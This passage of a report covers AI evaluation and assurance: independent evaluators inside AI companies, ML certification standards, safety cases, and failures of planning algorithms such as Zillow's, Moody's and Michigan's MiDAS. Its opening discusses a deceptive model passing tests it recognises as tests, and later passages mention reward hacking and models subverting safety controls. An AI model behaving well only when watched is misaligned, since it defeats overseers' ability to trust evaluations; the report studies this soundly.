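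A small calculation shows how much evidence this can destroy. Suppose that an honest model always passes a certain test, and that a deceptive model misbehaves in 60% of such tests if it does not recognise them. A pass then multiplies the odds of honesty by 1/0.4 = 2.5, which raises a tester's confidence from 50% to 71%. Now suppose that the deceptive model recognises 80% of the tests and behaves well in all of those. Its chance of passing is

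0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88,

so a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.14 and raises confidence to 53%.

Running more tests helps if recognising one test doesn't change the model's chance of recognising the others. A deceptive model would then pass 20 in a row only about 8% of the time. But a model that recognises one artificial scenario will probably recognise others built in the same way. If it recognises them all, passing them is no evidence of honesty, however many the tester runs.

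Testers can check the chain of thought for signs that the model recognised it was being tested, and set aside those tests. This works only as long as such recognition appears in the chain of thought. Testers can also study how models behave during ordinary work inside the company, where there is no artificial scenario to recognise. Either method requires much deeper access than outside testers usually get.

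### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious people. Evaluators can instead examine this information and publish their evidence and conclusions.

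*Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look under the Hood* (Syzov, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes more of the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

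OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safety controls. They will look at training, evaluations and internal use, and check whether the relevant reasoning would be detectable.

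Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot to judge how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read raw chains of thought, selected alignment tests and many transcripts from earlier runs, though Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI granted. Transluce accepts no payment beyond computing costs and equipment.

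Critics make the same point about the whole programme. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment.

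The limits on publication may matter more than the limits on access. OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models, which include the main model in the Hugging Face incident. Under these terms, Transluce could have found that model's faults before the incident and reported them to OpenAI and its board's safety committee, which receives the unredacted findings, but not to Hugging Face or the public. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). That is reasonable for a security flaw that others could exploit, but it delays the warning to everyone else.

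Evaluators also depend on companies' willingness to give them access. METR took no payment for its July investigation, though it accepted about $400,000 in credits for running OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's planned remedies. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the planned remedies would work.

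### Systems that passed and then failed

Most organisations that deploy agents use models built by others and run their own tests before release. Kota, in the technology news site VentureBeat, says that across the site's repeated surveys, roughly 42% to 52% of companies that test before release had shipped an AI agent or language-model feature in the past 12 months that passed its tests but failed in use.

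The upper part of that range agrees with a June 2026 survey of 157 companies with 100 or more employees (VentureBeat, 2026, *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap*). Half said they had shipped an agent that passed internal evaluations and then failed a customer, and one in four reported more than one such failure. The respondents chose to take part, so the results are indicative rather than precise. Even a random sample of 157 would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

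The lower end of the 42% to 52% range matches an October survey, in which 42% of respondents who test before release said their tests had missed failures. About half of those failures reached customers. If that proportion holds for companies, about 21% had a failure that customers noticed, compared with 50% in June. Testing is unlikely to have improved that much in four months. The two surveys probably differ in their questions or respondents, so the range seems to combine different kinds of failures.

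These are also percentages of companies, not systems. A company that releases 20 agents or features a year has a 50% chance of at least one failure if each has a 3.4% chance of failing after passing its tests. The June result could therefore occur even if the tests catch most faults. To measure how much the tests help, a survey would have to compare the failure rates of similar systems released with and without them.

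In June, only one in twenty respondents fully trusted automated evaluation, and the most commonly cited weakness was that results do not match what happens in the real world. Yet two-thirds already let agents' changes go live on automated evaluation alone or were working towards it. In October, 24% let agents make live changes without human review, and Kota reports that this group had far more failures slip past testing. The lack of review may explain this, but companies that skip review may also release changes more often, which gives them more chances to fail.

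## Development processes and safety cases

Suppose the grocery chain has two ordering networks that both reach 96% availability on the sales records for 2025. One team did not look at those records until it had finished training. The other used them to choose among 20 versions, so its score probably exaggerates how well the network will do. A reviewer could discover this difference only from the teams' notes on how they used the data, not by inspecting the networks or running them again on the same records.

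Engineers take evidence from a system's development as well as from the finished product. Aviation authorities have done so for decades because testing alone cannot demonstrate the reliability that critical flight systems need. Good development practice cannot demonstrate it either, but it raises the prior probability that a system has no faults.

The development process matters even more for a learned component than for conventional software. A compiler translates a program into machine instructions without changing what the program does. But a report quoted by Aviation Today (2021) points out that in training, the data, the code and even the hardware can affect the result. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) likewise writes, in a paper for regulators in Asia and the Pacific, that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop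 it".

### Evidence from each stage of development

Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, divide the life of a learned component into four stages and name the properties that the evidence from each should demonstrate:

| Stage | Result | Properties to demonstrate |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | Separate data for training and verification | Relevant, complete, balanced, accurate |
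| Model learning | A trained model | Performs well, robust, reusable, interpretable |
| Model verification | Test results and proofs | Comprehensive, relevant to the context of use, comprehensible |
| Model deployment | A working system | Fit for purpose, tolerant of the model's errors, adaptable |

Data are relevant if they match the conditions of use. A dataset of German road signs, for example, would not be relevant to a car intended for British roads. Data are complete if they include the combinations of conditions that matter, such as a promotion during a heatwave, and balanced if they contain enough examples of each group, such as small stores. They are accurate if the measurements and labels are right. Ashmore and colleagues treat checking relevance as validation, because it concerns the real world, and checking the other three properties as verification.

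Completeness is hard to judge because a system also receives unwanted inputs. A fly on a camera lens is part of normal use, but a cracked lens is a failure, and an attacker may alter the image. The grocery chain's data should also cover a broken till that reports no sales. In 2019, Ashmore and colleagues listed as open problems how to measure completeness for normal use and for attacks, and how to obtain examples of failures. Engineers can at least look for large regions of the input space with no examples, so that the system can detect when it is operating in one.

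The evidence from training is mostly a record of decisions, including the type of model, the settings and the error that training was meant to reduce. Machine learning engineers often use "validation" to mean the checks they make during training to adjust it. Ashmore and colleagues warn that this differs from validation in software engineering.

If a model fails verification, the developers return to the data or the training. They should record how often this happens, because each repeated use of the verification data increases the risk of fitting the model to it. Having a separate team verify the model with its own data reduces this risk. At deployment, the evidence concerns the surrounding system, for example whether a hand-written rule catches an excessive order and whether staff can restore the previous version.

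### From a V to a W

Engineers often draw the development of a safety-critical system as a V. On the left side, they break down the requirements for the whole system into requirements for each part, and programmers write the code at the bottom. On the right side, testers check each part, then the assembled parts, and finally the whole system, each against the requirements at the same height on the left.

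This works because people can follow the design from top to bottom. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the draft aviation standard for machine learning, explains that current certification assumes humans design software for other humans to read and can trace the source code to functional requirements. Nobody can trace a network's weights to a requirement in this way.

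In 2020, a joint project by EASA and Daedalean, a company developing a visual system to detect other aircraft, adapted the V into a W. The W consists of one V for designing the model and another for putting it into the aircraft (EASA and Daedalean, 2021). In the design V, developers write requirements for the learned component, prepare the data, plan the training, train the model and verify the result. In the implementation V, they turn the model into a program for the aircraft's computer and verify that program. They also check the data and the training independently before returning to the requirements for the whole system.

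EASA's March 2024 concept paper sets detailed objectives for these steps. Developers should be able to trace data to their origin, and they need separate data sets for training, tuning and final testing. Experts in the field should check that the operational domain is correct and complete.

Work on the data can also create new requirements. Suppose the grocery chain's data team discards all days without a temperature reading. The network never learns to handle a missing reading, so the system needs a working temperature feed, which the original requirements did not include. EASA wants developers to report such derived requirements to the people who assess the safety of the whole system.

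The implementation V deals with the gap between a network on a developer's computer and the copy that runs in use. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, show how engineers can carry test results across this gap. Suppose that a network may misjudge salad sales by an average of at most 6, and that the trained version misjudges them by 5.6 on the test data. If no prediction by the copy differs from the original's by more than ε, then

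average error of the copy ≤ 5.6 + ε.

The copy therefore meets the requirement on those data if ε is at most 0.4, and the engineers don't have to repeat the whole evaluation on the new machine. Valot and colleagues also define four levels of detail for describing the network. The simplest gives only the mathematics, while the fullest specifies the number format, order of operations and hardware so that the two versions give identical outputs.

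Under EASA's concept paper, developers should also analyse harm to the environment and human health over the system's whole life, including indirect effects such as an increase in air traffic, and assess whether staff will lose skills. Few software standards cover consequences so far removed from the software's function.

Some objectives may be impossible to meet. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) notes that EASA wants evidence of stable behaviour across the whole operational domain, which no finite set of tests can provide. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) reports complaints that engineers can check some objectives only by experiment and others not at all. The W-shaped process also assumes that the developer controls the training. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) points out that a developer using another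 company's language model does not control its training. The grocery chain therefore could not follow the process for its purchasing agent.

### The main standards at the end of 2026

DO-178C covers aircraft software, and ED-324 (called ARP6983 in the United States) is meant to cover the learned components that DO-178C does not fit. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in cars. The AMLAS guidance applies to autonomous systems in any field, and the EU AI Act is a law that covers many kinds of AI.

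| Document | What it asks of a learned component | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | The same as of any program, including code that traces to requirements | In use since 2011 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | A W-shaped process, for less critical functions only | Draft |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | A safety argument that developers maintain from design to use | Published in 2024, revision planned |
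| AMLAS | Six stages, each of which supplies part of a safety case | Voluntary guidance from 2021 |
| EU AI Act | For high-risk systems, risk management, documentation and a conformity assessment | In force, but most high-risk duties start in December 2027 |

DO-178C is stricter for software whose failure could cause more harm. It sets 71 objectives for level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, and 26 for level D, where the effects would be minor. At levels A to C, the tests must also exercise the structure of the code, but a single input is often enough to do this for a neural network.

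The draft of ED-324 covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed after training. Developers cannot use it if their hazard assessment calls for a level stricter than C, which is for "major" failures. SAE International and EUROCAE received about 1,800 comments in the first ballot and were aiming to publish in June 2026. In December, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December and supporting documents due in 2027.

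Europe's aviation rules for AI are also unfinished. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), comments on EASA's first proposal closed in March, and as of September the agency had not published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual fields of aviation. EASA (2026) has extended its draft guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate with no human present.

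ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies to AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. Engineers use it with two older standards, one for malfunctions and one for systems that work as designed but not well enough. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that if the AI cannot meet its safety requirements, engineers may have to revise the requirements for the system around it. ISO decided in February 2026 to revise ISO/PAS 8800.

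*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already turned an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for the AI component. The grocery chain made a similar conversion when it derived a 20% limit on unsold short-life products from its 3% waste limit. Turning an acceptable number of injuries per mile into an error rate for a pedestrian detector is much harder. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) also finds ISO/PAS 8800 incomplete for language models because it has only a few short sections on whether an AI's values match people's.

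At each stage, AMLAS gives developers a template for part of the safety argument, which they fill in with evidence from that stage. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) cautions that people have to complete and check such templates by hand, which may be impractical for a large system with many learned components.

Under the EU AI Act, a provider must complete a conformity assessment before selling a high-risk system. Providers of most stand-alone systems, such as software for screening job applicants, do this assessment themselves. They check their quality management and documentation against the law and declare that the system complies. The Act requires providers to address known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so it covers some side effects but not others, such as food waste.

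Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments now in force have postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for AI embedded in products is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). The law firm Cooley explains that the duties were postponed because the technical standards companies needed to demonstrate compliance were not ready. The grocery chain's system would probably not count as high-risk, so the chain would have to decide for itself how much evidence to require.

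### A short safety case

A safety case puts the evidence from the process and the product into one argument. Suppose the grocery chain wants to claim that its ordering system is acceptably safe to use in all 100 stores for the next three months. That claim depends on four others:

| Claim | Argument and evidence | Counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No store receives more than 480 cases a night | A verifier proved this for the network, and a hand-written rule reduces any larger order | Two stores recently recorded stock in cases instead of single items |
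| Waste stays within each store's limit | Every store met its limit in a simulation of 2025, and five stores met theirs in a trial | There was no heatwave during the trial |
| Short-life products last until closing on at least 69% of days in every store | The same simulation and trial | All five trial stores were large |
| The system does no unacceptable harm that the other claims leave out | Two teams looked for hazards and interviewed staff, customers and 12 of the 40 farms that supply the chain | Monday orders rose by a third, and nobody asked the farms about Sunday work |

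The chain can deal with most of the counter-evidence by investigating further. It can check the stock records, simulate a heatwave, repeat the trial in small stores and, for the last claim, telephone the farms. If ten farms say that their workers will have to pick on Sundays, the managers must judge whether that is acceptable, which more simulation cannot settle. The answer may depend on whether the workers agreed to it and what they earn.

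The managers also have to judge whether the teams looked hard enough for other harms. They can roughly estimate how many hazards the teams missed by using a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose one team found 12 hazards, the other found 10, and 8 appear on both lists. The second team found two thirds of the first team's hazards. If it found two thirds of all hazards, there are 15 in total, of which the teams have found 14. This assumes that the teams searched independently, so the estimate is too low if neither would have thought of Sunday work.

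This judgement can account for most of the doubt about the whole case. If the managers think the four claims have a 2%, 5%, 5% and 15% chance of being false, they can be at least 73% confident that all four are true. Perfect evidence for the first three would raise this only to 85%.

### When the model changes

The safety case describes one version of the network. After retraining, the interviews with the farms are still useful, but the proof and the test results apply only to the old network. Engineers can run the proof again, but the tests are harder to replace. If engineers train the new network on records up to November 2026, they can no longer use the 2025 records as an independent test. December's records would be new to the network, but they include no heatwave.

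The chain can instead test its retraining procedure. It could train a network on the data available in January 2025, test it on the following month's data, and repeat this for every month of the year. If all 12 networks pass, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next one a 13 in 14 chance of passing, or about 93%. This is evidence about the procedure, so it no longer applies if the chain changes that procedure.

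Manufacturers of medical devices that use AI normally need new approval from the US Food and Drug Administration for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. With a predetermined change control plan, they can obtain approval for specified changes in advance. The plan describes the changes and how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Similarly, under the EU AI Act, changes to a system that continues to learn after release do not trigger a new assessment if the provider planned and documented them in the original one.

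A plan for the grocery chain might allow monthly retraining with the same inputs and the same type of network. Each new version would have to pass the proof and the metamorphic tests and meet the limits for every store, or the old version would stay in use. Adding weather forecasts as an input would fall outside the plan and require a new review. ISO similarly provides for re-evaluating the safety argument periodically and renewing approval after retraining.

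In shadow running, the new version produces orders that nobody sends, so the chain cannot see how those orders would affect later sales. The chain needs a staged release to measure that effect, perhaps in five stores for four weeks. If the new version causes a visible problem on 2% of store-nights, and these problems are independent, the trial has a 94% chance of revealing at least one. There would be about three problems on average, compared with 56 over the same period if all 100 stores switched at once.

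Staged release has two drawbacks here. Four weeks in five stores and another four in 20 would take longer than the month between retrainings, so the chain would have to retrain less often or release versions it had tested less thoroughly. Some side effects also appear only at full scale. Five stores' salad orders are probably too small to make a farm pick on Sundays, so that harm could begin only when the other 95 stores joined, after a trial that showed no problems.

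### Whether the process makes systems safer

Airliners have depended on certified software for decades, and investigators have blamed very few accidents on programs that failed to meet their requirements. But airlines don't fly comparable uncertified software, so nobody can measure how much certification contributed to this record. Backup systems, trained pilots and thorough accident investigations must also have helped.

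The record is also better evidence for verification than for validation. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. The software worked as specified, but the specification allowed a single sensor to trigger it.

*Software for Dependable Systems*, a 2007 National Academies report, concluded that a disciplined process is necessary but does not prove that a system is dependable. It called on developers to make explicit claims about a system and support them with evidence that others could examine. It also said there were too few data on software failures to tell which methods work.

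In a 2025 report on machine learning, the National Academies argue that systems that keep meeting new kinds of objects and events must keep adapting, so developers have to collect data, retrain and verify repeatedly. Most of the favourable record in aviation comes from software that people wrote by hand and changed slowly, so it offers only weak support for a process built around frequent retraining.

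Critics of safety cases often cite the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The official Nimrod Review, which Charles Haddon-Cave published in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case should have exposed the danger. The people who prepared the safety case had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and they treated the exercise as paperwork. They left over 40% of the hazards they had listed unresolved.

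Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed the STPA method of hazard analysis, argues more generally that people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it is not. She would rather ask them to show how it could be unsafe. Her criticism applies to the grocery chain too, since the managers who approve the safety case also want the savings expected from the system.

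Defenders reply that a safety case can include the search for counter-evidence. Assurance 2.0, a newer method that *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* applies to driverless cars, requires writers to record reasons each claim might be false and to answer them. Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep safety cases, but he recommended that they be shorter and written by people who know the equipment. He proposed calling them "risk cases" to discourage complacency.

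These reforms are sensible, but a company can still fill in a column for counter-evidence without looking hard for any. The chain could test its reviewers by giving them a copy of the safety case with planted errors, such as a trial that left out small stores, and counting how many they find. If they miss most of the errors, their approval of the real document is weak evidence that it is sound.

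## The case against unverified algorithms in organisational planning

Few organisations write a safety case for the program that sets their prices, budget or staff rota. Many of these planning algorithms are spreadsheets, and many have had no formal test. The claim that such algorithms are likely to behave incorrectly follows from four premises:

1. Planning algorithms use proxies and assumptions in place of what the organisation wants to know.
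2. Conditions change, so assumptions that were once true become false.
3. One algorithm makes many decisions, and those decisions affect the data it later receives.
4. Nobody has the job of checking it.

The first two premises explain why errors arise, the third why they can do a lot of damage, and the fourth why they last.

### How errors arise and spread

A hospital that wants to help its neediest patients cannot measure need directly, so it may predict each patient's future cost instead. This works only if patients with greater needs also cost more. Testing the accuracy of the cost predictions will not show whether that is true.

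A model's assumptions can also stop being true. Suppose a budget model relies on ten independent assumptions, such as a stable exchange rate, and each has a 95% chance of staying true in any given year. The chance that all ten stay true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, after one year and about 36% after two. Some failures will hardly affect the budget, but the model's output doesn't show which ones matter.

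Using one algorithm across many stores can increase the total error because shared errors do not cancel out. If 100 store managers each misjudge a salad order by about 10, some too high and others too low, the total is typically wrong by about √100 × 10 = 100 salads. If one algorithm orders 10 too many for every store, the total is wrong by 1,000. The algorithm's decisions also limit what the organisation can learn. A lender never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, just as the grocery chain's system never recorded the salads it could have sold after the shelf was empty.

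The evidence that organisations rarely check the software their staff build is old but consistent. Rittweger and Langan (2010), in *Spreadsheet Risk Management in Organisations*, cite a 1992 survey of 107 information systems executives. Only 15% reported having rules that required audits of these applications, and where rules or guidelines existed, staff fully complied only 10% of the time. Panko and Ordway (2008), in *Sarbanes-Oxley*, describe a vicious cycle in which firms that do not test their spreadsheets never learn how many errors the spreadsheets contain, and so see no need to test them.

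Staff may also follow an output that is plainly bad. *Computer says what?* (2017), an article from the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, discusses the passenger whom police removed by force from a United Airlines flight that year. According to the article, staff were following an algorithm's instructions to offer passengers $800 to leave and then, when nobody accepted, to remove the four least valuable customers. The designers had probably never considered what would happen if one of the four refused, and the staff did not realise they could overrule the result.

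### What audits of spreadsheets found

These mechanisms make errors plausible but do not show how common errors are. The best data on their frequency come from audits of spreadsheets that organisations were already using.

Panko and Ordway report that audits of 88 spreadsheets from seven sources found errors in 94% of them. *Study finds 94% of business spreadsheets have critical errors* (2024) presented this figure as a new finding, although the study it covered was a review of earlier research. An older tally in *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) found errors in only 24% of 367 spreadsheets, but most of the older audits used methods that would miss many errors. The more recent audits in the tally found errors in at least 86%.

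Powell, Baker and Lawson (2009), in *Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, point out that three of the seven sources behind the 94% were unpublished and that most barely explained what they counted as an error. They also question Panko's estimate that 5.2% of formulas are wrong. Most of the spreadsheets behind that estimate came from one study, which counted the questions auditors raised about early drafts. Without that study, the rate falls to 1.3%, based on 13 spreadsheets.

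They then audited 50 spreadsheets themselves, from companies, a college, a state agency and public websites. Trained students and recent graduates used two error-checking programs and reviewed the formulas, without speaking to the spreadsheets' creators. They found errors in 47 of the 50, again 94%. This count includes poor practices, such as typing a number into a formula that should refer to another cell. Wrong results alone appeared in 43 spreadsheets (86%) and affected 0.87% of the 270,722 formulas.

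So low an error rate can still spoil most spreadsheets. *Correctness is not enough* (2008) gives the probability that a spreadsheet with n different formulas has at least one error as

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

where p is the share of formulas that are wrong. If p is 1%, a spreadsheet with 100 different formulas has a 63% chance of containing an error, and one with 300 has a 95% chance. The formula treats errors as independent, but in practice they cluster. In the audit of 50, nearly half of the spreadsheets had error rates below 2%, while one had a rate of 28%.

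The auditors could also have missed errors. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) notes that they spent an average of only 3.25 hours on each spreadsheet. They were looking for faulty formulas, which is verification, and could not tell whether a spreadsheet addressed the right problem.

### How many of the errors mattered

In a follow-up study, *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, Powell, Lawson and Baker (2008) measured the effect of each error. They audited 25 spreadsheets from five organisations and discussed every suspected error with the spreadsheet's builder. Of 381 suspected errors, 117 were real. Correcting 47 of those changed nothing, often because the wrong cell happened to contain the same number as the right one. Most of the others changed a result by less than 10%, but four changed one by more than 100%,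 and the largest was worth over $100 million.

The share of faulty spreadsheets depends heavily on what counts as an error:

| Audit | Spreadsheets | What counted | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coopers & Lybrand, 1997 | 23 | A key result wrong by at least 5% | 91% |
| Powell and colleagues, first study | 50 | Any error or poor practice | 94% |
| Powell and colleagues, first study | 50 | A wrong result | 86% |
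| Powell and colleagues, follow-up | 25 | An error that the builder confirmed | 64% |
| Powell and colleagues, follow-up | 25 | A confirmed error that changed a number | At most 44% |

The last figure comes from the study's counts for each organisation, which imply that at most 11 of the 25 spreadsheets had such an error. It is probably the best guide to whether errors matter, because the builders could correct the auditors' misunderstandings. But it may be low, because the builders had volunteered and the researchers had asked them for spreadsheets they understood well. The Coopers & Lybrand figure may be high if clients mainly sent the accountants spreadsheets they already distrusted. Two professional auditors whom Panko interviewed put the share of spreadsheets with "show stopper" errors at about 5%.

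None of these audits compared tested spreadsheets with untested ones. The nearest thing to a comparison is in the follow-up study, where five spreadsheets from a small consulting firm with a demanding culture had no errors. Two spreadsheets from another organisation contained 66 of the 117 errors.

A wrong number does not always lead to a bad decision. Caulkins, Morrison and Weidemann (2005), in *Spreadsheet Errors and Decision Making*, interviewed 45 managers and analysts. All but one had found errors in spreadsheets, and 25 of the 44 whose answers could be classified were seriously worried about the consequences. Others trusted people to notice any large mistake. To check for errors, 96% relied on a quick look at whether the final figures seemed reasonable, and only 13% used test cases.

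That quick look sometimes missed errors. By luck, one analyst found an error worth several million dollars on the night of the board presentation. A large nonprofit used a faulty worksheet for several years, which affected contracts worth about $10 million. At least eight people said that important spreadsheets sometimes received less review than ordinary ones, because they were urgent, confidential or the work of an independent-minded executive.

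### Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes in 2018 to renovate and resell them. Its offers relied on the Zestimate, a machine learning estimate of a home's value. The company had tested the Zestimate against actual sales, and in 2021 published a median error of 6.9% for homes not on the market.

In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). It reduced the stated value of its unsold homes by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for (Zillow Group, 2021). That is about $31,000 for each home it bought that quarter. The company closed its home-buying programme and announced it would cut a quarter of its staff. The home-buying division lost $881 million before tax in 2021: $539 million in the first nine months and, according to Zillow Group's next results, $342 million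 in the last three.

The algorithm may not have been the main problem, although the chief executive blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc* (2024), a federal court order, summarises investors' allegations that managers raised the algorithm's offers by up to 7% to buy homes faster. Zillow's sales that quarter averaged about $387,000 a home, and 7% of that is $27,000. If managers often added the full amount, this alone could explain most of the write-down. An earlier order, *Barua v. Zillow Group Inc et al* (2022), describes a complaint that Zillow also removed its pricing experts from some initial offers. The allegations remain unproven, and Law360 reports that the trial will begin in September 2027.

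A buyer in Zillow's position also needs to test its estimates on the homes it would end up buying. Suppose the estimates are right on average, their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5%, and owners know what their homes are worth. Owners will accept the offers that are too high and refuse the rest, so the accepted offers will be 0.8 × 5% = 4% too high on average. A test on all homes would miss this bias because the estimates are right on average across all homes.

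### Moody's mortgage ratings

Moody's rates the risk of bonds, including securities backed by bundles of mortgages. In 2000, it introduced M3 Prime, a model that estimated losses on mortgages to borrowers with good credit. In 2006, it added a version for riskier, subprime loans. Both were conventional statistical models, not machine learning in the modern sense.

In an article republished by Warwick Business School, three management researchers use Moody's to illustrate "algorithmic inertia", in which an organisation uses a model to follow a changing world but doesn't update the model enough. Moody's did run checks. It simulated losses under 1,250 economic scenarios, and committees of analysts could adjust the results. But it based its loss estimates for subprime loans on how safer loans had performed. It also kept assuming that credit scores predicted default well, while borrowers learned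 to inflate their scores and lenders asked for less proof of income.

The work was also divided between analysts who built the model and committees that used it, and few people understood the whole. A managing director told the official inquiry that a senior credit committee had never discussed the decline in lending standards. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. In 2017, it agreed to pay $864 million to settle government claims over its ratings.

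Better validation might not have prevented this. The banks that issued the securities also paid for the ratings, so Moody's had a reason to avoid bad news about its models. The researchers report that Moody's altered the models to make them cheaper and more profitable rather than more accurate.

### A health-risk score and a sepsis alarm

Two hospital algorithms each passed one test but failed a more relevant one. Many American health systems use a commercial score to choose patients for extra care, such as help from a dedicated nurse. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one such score at a large hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The algorithm had learned to predict each patient's medical costs from insurance claims, and its predictions were about equally accurate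 for both groups.

Less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same level of illness, partly because Black patients have less access to care. For patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the difference was about $1,800 a year. As a result, Black patients had to be sicker to receive the same score. At the level that triggered automatic selection for the programme, they had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

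In this report's terms, the algorithm met its specification, which was to predict cost, but failed validation because the hospital wanted to find the sickest patients. The researchers worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%. They did not measure how much harm the missing care had done.

The second algorithm predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which sells hospital records software, fitted a simple machine learning model to about 405,000 past hospital visits, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic's own tests gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

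Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The AUC was 0.63. At a typical alarm setting, the model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. It flagged 18% of all patients, of whom only about one in eight had sepsis. The AUC rose to 0.80 when scores from the first three hours after sepsis began were included, but doctors may have ordered tests or treatment by then, so a high score may partly reflect what they already suspected. The study did not measure deaths.

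### Michigan's fraud system

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, a program that looked for fraud in benefit claims. It used hand-written rules, not machine learning. One rule spread a person's earnings evenly over a three-month quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first four weeks, lost the job and then claimed benefits would appear to have earned $500 in each of the 13 weeks, and so to have lied about being out of work.

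MiDAS sent questionnaires, often to online accounts that people no longer used, and could treat a failure to respond as evidence of fraud. Penalties reached four times the disputed benefits. Until August 2015, the agency let MiDAS decide many cases without human review.

Michigan's unemployment agency later re-examined its fraud findings. Robert Charette reports in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018) that 85% of the 40,195 findings made by the program alone were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,589 in which staff had taken some part. Together that is about 44,000 false accusations. Some people lost tax refunds or wages, and the state later agreed to a $20 million settlement.

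The two error rates suggest that human review helped, although staff may have handled different kinds of cases. But staff who started from cases the program had flagged still wrongly accused thousands of people.

### Agents that run a business

AI agents can now make plans, not just supply forecasts for them. For about a month in spring 2025, a Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with help from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the shop's value fell from $1,000 to below $800. The agent sold metal cubes at a loss and offered a staff discount although nearly all its customers were staff. It also told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

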